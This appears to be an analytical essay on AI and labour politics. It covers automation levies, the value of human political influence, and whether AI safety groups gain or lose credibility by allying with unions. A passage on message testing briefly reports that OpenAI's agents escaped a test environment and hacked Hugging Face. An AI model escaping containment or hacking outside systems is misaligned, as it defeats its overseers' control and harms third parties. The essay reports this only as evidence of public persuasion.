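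*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several general levies proposed this year, including a 10 per cent surcharge on AI usage charges from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, and a 3 per cent levy on revenue from model use, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has floated. The rates are similar to those in the economic models. But these levies would also fall on AI that assists workers, and Leicht and Ball object that they could penalise an established firm for equipping its staff to compete. The two would rather raise corporate income tax, which would pay for help without slowing AI use in particular.

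Until there is general support for displaced workers, slowing automation in one occupation can be better than doing nothing if the workers have few savings and can't find other work soon, and if customers lose little by waiting. The ban on full automation at East Coast ports might qualify, since automation there seems to reduce costs only modestly. Keeping safe robotaxis off city streets is harder to defend, because the delay leads to injuries among passengers and pedestrians that the robotaxis would have prevented.

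An expiry date on protection would help only if people believed in it. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that when Colombia opened its economy to imports in 1990, it should have kept about a quarter of its tariffs for ten years. The government had planned to go slowly but cut tariffs within two years, partly because it feared that a change in the political climate would stop a gradual reform halfway. An occupation that has organised to win ten years of protection will probably still be organised when that protection is due to end, and could lobby to extend it.

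### Adding a value for human influence

None of these estimates includes the influence the public might lose if institutions no longer needed people. Lehr and Restrepo note that the weights in their formula can reflect political as well as ethical considerations, but those weights apply to people's incomes. It would be more natural to treat lost influence like pollution. The tax on each use of AI would then rise by the amount of influence that use removes, multiplied by the value of that influence.

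This would affect how long automation should be slowed and in which jobs, as well as the size of the tax. The present case for slowing automation weakens as workers find new jobs, but the case based on influence could grow as fewer people do work that institutions need. Replacing soldiers or election officials might remove far more influence than replacing the same number of warehouse staff, so the best policy could include permanent rules for a few occupations.

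In the version of the example where 40 per cent of clerks find work in time, the delay costs $9,000 more per clerk than it is worth, or $9 million for all 1,000. To justify that, keeping the clerks for another year would have to give the public influence worth at least $9 million, or 3 or 4 cents for each American adult. The same delay for 10 million workers would have a net cost of about $350 per adult. The value of the influence probably isn't proportional to the number of workers, because losing the last people able to refuse an order could make an enormous difference to people's power, even if losing the first thousand clerks makes none.

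Nobody has a credible estimate of what this kind of political influence is worth to compare with the $9 million. People don't buy or sell it, at least not legally, so it has no observable price. Researchers could ask people what they would pay to keep it, but answers to such questions often barely change when the risk becomes ten times larger. The evidence from unions and oil states doesn't show how much influence one more job preserves.

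Suppose that losing this influence for good would be as bad as losing ten years of American output, or about $300 trillion. Reducing the chance of that loss by one in a million would be worth $300 million, far more than the delay would cost, but reducing it by one in a billion would be worth only $300,000, which is less than the delay would cost. Existing evidence is not enough to distinguish between those two probabilities. It is easier to compare how much influence different measures protect for the same money. Delaying the automation of claims clerks' work at a private insurer by a year would probably protect much less per dollar than a law that limits how far a government may automate its police.

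## Whether association with protectionism discredits concern about human influence

Nobody can observe how valuable political influence is, so legislators considering whether to protect it rely heavily on its advocates. Many of those advocates also want to keep their jobs. When an actors' union warns that AI could escape human control, a listener may suspect that the union is really worried about synthetic actors. AI safety groups, which campaign to prevent catastrophic harm and loss of human control, therefore have to decide whether union support is worth the suspicion it brings.

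### How an alliance could hurt or help

Union support could make audiences discount concern about human influence, because people trust a warning less when the person giving it would gain from being believed. It could also give opponents an easier target. A company that wants to defeat a bill on safety testing can talk instead about the Teamsters' demand for an operator in every driverless taxi, which is harder to defend than the bill. Job demands could also displace other AI measures, since a legislature has limited time and a governor who has helped actors may feel that he has dealt with AI.

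A safety group can limit how much people discount its concerns by finding speakers with no job at stake, and it can refuse to endorse weak demands. It can do little to stop union demands from crowding out its concerns, because unions will press those demands whether or not safety groups join them.

Unions have large, organised memberships. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The unions in the AFL-CIO have nearly 15 million members. Most of them joined for reasons unrelated to AI, but in Olson's theory large groups usually get their political power through organisations that people joined for other reasons. An alliance with unions could give people concerned about human influence an organisation they would struggle to build themselves.

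If unions, churches and conservative broadcasters all sign one statement, a legislator can also infer that supporting it will probably anger few voters and that it is less likely to serve only one trade's interests.

### Arguments and testimony

As in the Utah dispute, a suspect motive does not refute an argument, but it can be a good reason to trust testimony less. Anyone can check a union's argument that a government with automated police could ignore a court order, but most listeners have to take the union's word for it when it reports that studios are misusing its members' replicas.

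A union's support need not make anyone trust its partners less. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will seriously weaken public control of government. A union would warn of this 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false. A family-policy institute with no jobs to protect would warn of it 40 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. These figures are invented, and the first four rows of the table assume that the two groups make up their minds separately.

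| Who gives the warning | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| The union | 22% |
| The institute | 50% |
| Both | 53% |
| Both, but the institute may have traded its signature | 26% |

The union's warning adds little to the institute's, but doesn't weaken it. In the last row, the listener thinks there is an even chance that the institute signed in return for the union's help with something else, and would have signed whatever it believed. That suspicion removes most of the evidential value of the institute's warning. People can therefore reasonably trust a group less if an alliance makes them doubt that the group reached its own view. They may also trust it less simply because of who its allies are.

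### Research on interested speakers and mixed coalitions

People notice a speaker's interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power but had little effect when he argued for giving them less.

People discount sources that have a stake in the outcome, even when they can see the evidence. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that differed in rigour and in who had funded them. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Company funding reduced the odds by about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones. If doctors respond this way to research in their own field, voters are unlikely to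 judge a union's argument purely on its merits.

Discounting can also help voters. Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County who had faced five competing ballot measures on insurance in 1988. Those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry favoured, voted much like those who knew the details.

All three studies concern the speaker's own interest, whereas a safety group that works with a union has to worry about the union's interest. Research on radical flanks is closer to this situation. In two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a faction using radical tactics increased support for a moderate faction in the same movement, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. A union that wants a permanent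 ban on port automation has a radical demand but mostly uses ordinary tactics, so these results give little reason to expect it to help or harm a safety group that asks for less.

Studies of lobbying suggest that diverse coalitions do well, at least under some conditions. Geoffrey Lorenz examined thousands of bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and found that committees were more likely to take up those supported by a wide range of interests. Wiebke Marie Junk studied 50 policy issues in five European countries and found that diversity helped coalitions on prominent issues but not on obscure ones. Neither study was an experiment, and a bill that is already likely to pass may attract a wider range of supporters.

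### Leicht's three options

Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025) gives the clearest account of the choice. Leicht expected job losses to dominate the politics of AI, because voters notice them and vote on them, and politicians have promised jobs for generations. Safety advocates could respond in three ways, each with a drawback.

They could ally with incumbents, by which he means people and firms that AI threatens to displace. This would suit advocates who want AI development to slow down, and they would benefit if a public backlash brought new politicians to power. But officials who favour technology, such as David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, would find it harder to see safety policy as compatible with their own aims.

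Safety advocates could instead ally with disruptors, who also believe AI will transform the world but are more optimistic about how easily that will go well. In early 2025 this meant seeking the support of the faction in power. If voters later turned against AI, safety policy could lose support along with the disruptors.

Or they could stay neutral and offer technical advice to both sides. But slowing development or signing treaties requires large sacrifices, and Leicht doubts that politicians will make them for measures that serve neither side's programme. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because opponents can call the whole field partisan if even a few organisations take sides.

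His precedent for an alliance with incumbents is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The state could also have held them liable for some harms. More than 125 Hollywood figures asked Governor Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). They included SAG-AFTRA's president and its chief negotiator, Crabtree-Ireland. The union and the National Organization for Women also each wrote to the governor, according to *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

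The bill would not have reserved any roles for human actors, and the letter described it as "about protecting everyone". *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* describes the campaign as the first in which celebrities organised for AI rules that went beyond their industry's direct interests. The campaign is therefore a good test of whether a union's reputation affects how people judge the other causes it supports.

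Union support apparently did not discredit the bill, and there is no sign that it contributed to the bill's defeat. The opponents described by the Los Angeles Times, including Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, argued mainly that the bill would hold back innovation. The letter's signatories, by contrast, did question motives, complaining of "billionaire opponents". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

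There is slightly more evidence of crowding out. Twelve days before vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed two bills that protect performers from unauthorised digital replicas, so performers got the protection they wanted while the general safety bill failed. However, the AI industry fought SB 1047 much harder than the performers' bills, which may be enough to explain the different outcomes. Newsom also evidently remained interested in AI safety after helping the performers, because a year later he signed a milder law that requires developers of advanced models to publish safety information and protects employees who report serious dangers.

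### A preference for narrow groups

By September 2025 Leicht had become more worried about alliances. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that a popular movement would have to draw on feelings about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, and that those causes would gradually take it over. He also argues that a mass movement can't easily change its demands, although useful safety policy has to change with the technology, and that opponents would blame every safety organisation for the movement's worst moments.

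He would prefer separate groups, each speaking for one constituency on one issue, such as workers on labour or artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Since such groups are not mainly about AI safety, their mistakes would damage the AI safety cause less.

The arrangement depends on outsiders seeing the groups as independent. Leicht himself reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where safety money goes and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to the field's big funders. If those funders also paid for the narrow groups, officials could dismiss those groups too. The last row of the table describes the same suspicion in a listener, caused there by traded signatures rather than grants.

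His views also imply that keeping away from unions would not prevent crowding out. In *AI & Jobs*, he argues that politicians will act on job losses whatever safety experts do, and that they will copy existing proposals, such as the limits on port automation, if experts don't offer workable ones. He opposes such limits, but he advises experts to join the debate with better ideas, since those with none to offer will lose their place in it.

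### The Declaration and the letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, chose a broad coalition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles that came out of a January meeting in New Orleans. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the declaration on 4 March with the support of SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Other supporters included the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and individuals as politically different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

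The Declaration's preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators and caregivers and then in most jobs and decision-making roles, which concentrates power in unaccountable institutions. This is close to the argument about gradual disempowerment. The Declaration calls for broadly shared prosperity and says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support, but it does not call for reserving any occupation for humans. One of its principles would hold AI systems that perform functions in law, health or therapy to the same duties as human professionals, which assumes that AI will do some of that work.

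Critics would therefore struggle to call the text protectionist, but its breadth comes partly from vagueness. "Democratic support" could mean a law requiring a driver in every truck, or an election won by a party promising to allow driverless trucks. Signatories also agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a senator can't tell from the document which bill they would all support.

The Future of Life Institute then signed a letter that others had written, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), joining by 7 May, after the letter had gone to Congress. Labour groups led the letter, and its signatories include the AFL-CIO, the service employees' union SEIU and the Writers Guild of America West. Encode signed both the letter and the Declaration, so even the group Leicht treats as a model of narrow focus works in broad coalitions.

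The letter deals with discrimination, surveillance at work and job security, and does not mention AI escaping human control, so a suspicious reader could see the institute's signature as a favour to the unions. But the letter also asks Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed. Safety groups have their own reason to want this, since California's safety law would be at risk if Congress overrode the states. Like the Declaration, the letter does not demand that AI be kept out of any job.

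### The argument among safety advocates

Supporters of broad coalitions think the cautious approach has already failed. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that can lend it power. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to reach people by "side roads", through their worries about children, data centres and work. Leicht objects that a broad coalition would turn AI safety into an "omnicause", and that safety would drop out of whatever law eventually passed.

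*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that safety advocates should take part only in politics that their aims require. It compares those who do more to an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which makes people wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay blames the polarisation of climate policy partly on fossil-fuel companies that spent decades portraying it as left-wing, and partly on activists who made this easier by commenting on unrelated issues.

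Whether protecting jobs is a separate cause depends on which danger someone has in mind. A person who fears that a rogue system will kill everyone can treat dock work as a distraction. But the essay counts preventing humanity's full disempowerment among the movement's aims, and if people keep influence partly because others need their work, that aim requires labour policy too. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues along these lines, citing Kulveit and colleagues. It also calls for AI developers to pay royalties to the creators whose work trains their models. A critic could easily use that demand to portray the whole paper as lobbying for artists, although the argument about influence does not depend on it.

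Some advocates doubt that unions would be loyal allies. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a forum discussion about unionising AI company employees, one participant compares them with unions of fossil-fuel workers, police and longshoremen, whose interests often diverge from the public's. Staff might want their employer to sell as much AI as possible. Another participant replies that ordinary employees without shares face the same risks as everyone else and receive little of the profit, so they should want more caution than their managers do. The split between electricians and office workers over data centres suggests that both could be right about different unions.

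### Whether critics have used the alliance

If association with job protection discredited the wider concern, the AI industry's defenders would probably exploit it, but they mostly attack other targets, such as donors and companies. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

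The R Street Institute goes further and applies Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and grants that many are sincere. The bootleggers are large AI companies, not unions, and they may want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. The institute groups fears of unemployment with fears of extinction as "technopanics", and it calls the fear of structural unemployment possibly overstated. This is a mild case of tying one concern to another, though the institute criticizes the advocates' arguments rather than their allies.

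People who accuse unions of protectionism, such as Suderman, have generally criticized the unions' own demands. The closest case of protectionism being used to discredit a concern may be Meier's remark in Utah that resistance to AI prescribing came from economic interests, which dismissed a safety warning by pointing to doctors' incomes. But the doctors were speaking for themselves, and their warning was about patients' health, not political influence.

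Safety advocates have suffered more from other associations than from those with protectionists, such as a joint letter with a teachers' union. Leicht mentions the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded the field. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. In April 2026 police arrested a man for throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack.

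### Whether the alliance has won votes

The best candidate for a success is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws, which Republican leaders had put into a budget bill. Leicht attributes the vote to genuine public support for regulation, which reached Republicans through Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. He thinks the opposition persuaded senators because it looked spontaneous, and that an organised movement would have spoiled the effect.

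But some of the opposition was organised and had its own interests. Blackburn objected that the moratorium would leave children and creators exposed to technology companies. Tennessee had recently passed a law, popular with Nashville's musicians, against using AI to imitate a performer's voice. Concern for one occupation helped preserve every state's power to pass safety laws, and this doesn't seem to have discredited those laws. How much it helped is unclear, because many governors and state attorneys general, including Republicans, also opposed the moratorium.

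SB 1047 is weaker evidence. It passed the California Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but the Hollywood letter went to the governor almost a month later and can't have influenced those votes. The Declaration has so far produced signatures and publicity but no law.

### What polls and message tests show

The Future of Life Institute published its own poll with the Declaration. In February 2026 it asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI, and 80 per cent preferred the one in which humans stay in charge, against 10 per cent for fast development with few rules. Support for human control was 89 per cent among Kamala Harris voters and 73 per cent among Trump voters. The preferred statement also promised privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, so its broad support is unsurprising. More importantly, nobody compared respondents who knew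 that unions backed these ideas with respondents who didn't.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared job and safety messages directly. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and chose which would do most and least to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation and later signed the Declaration. Because respondents had to choose between messages, a low score does not mean that they disbelieved a message or that hearing it alongside one about jobs would change their minds. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

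In a March 2024 experiment, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. ScienceBlog reports that these warnings barely changed support for policy responses, which included limits on automation, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People may take such forecasts more seriously now that AI does far more work than it did in early 2024.

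The most relevant test is also the least rigorous. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, then describing how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and only then raising the possibility of catastrophe. Engagious did not publish the number of participants or name a client.

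In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. This is somewhat surprising, because executives who call their own product dangerous seem to be speaking against their interest. Perhaps conservatives heard the warnings as advertising, or distrust these executives. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident, and both groups found catastrophe believable. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully explain the improvement. Whatever the cause, the talk of jobs at the start did not stop people from taking the larger danger seriously.

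Research on crowding out has mostly examined whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, rather than the reverse. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. If people can hold both worries, talk about jobs may not drive out concern about control either. But the two subjects can still compete for limited time, as when a committee can hold only one hearing on AI in a month.

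Concern about AI is also too widespread for opponents to blame it on a few threatened trades. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered seven countries, found that support for regulating AI did not differ between occupations. A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 71 per cent of American voters take a negative view of how AI will affect society.

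Few voters who worry about AI treat it as urgent. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument carried out in May and June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Safety groups therefore seem to lack public attention more than public belief, and unions are better placed to help them gain attention than credibility.

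### What would show discrediting

So far nobody has shown that association with job protection discredits concern about human influence. Research on speakers with a stake in the outcome suggests that audiences will probably discount the concern somewhat when unions voice it. The idea that they will also discount it when the unions' partners voice it is a guess, and the few political cases give it little support. Those cases give only modest support to the opposite claim, that the alliance wins votes.

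An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give everyone the same short argument for keeping governments dependent on people, and vary only who had signed it and what else they wanted:

- a safety group alone
- the safety group and a union
- the safety group, the union and a conservative family organisation
- the safety group and the union, with an added demand for a permanent ban on automating the union's jobs

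If support fell as soon as the union signed, audiences would be discounting the message because of the union's involvement. If it fell only when the demand was added, the demand would be the cause, and safety groups could work with unions as long as they stayed out of such campaigns. If adding the family organisation restored the lost support, a broader coalition would be a remedy. Researchers should also ask people why they think the safety group signed, since the best reason to trust it less is a suspicion that it signed in exchange for something. To detect a fall in support from 50 to 45 per cent reliably, they would need about 1,600 people for each version, or 6,400 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

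Voters may react differently from legislators, who know the unions and their demands much better. Researchers could send versions of the same letter to legislative offices and compare how many agree to meet. They could also look for legislators who supported a safety bill until a union endorsed it, or who cited the endorsement as their reason for voting no.

Testing for crowding out requires different evidence, because it could happen even if everyone found the safety argument credible. Researchers could count the hearings, bills and floor time that legislatures devote to jobs and to control of AI, before and after a wave of layoffs. If time spent on jobs displaced time spent on control, they could then check whether the drop was smaller in states where unions and safety groups campaign together.
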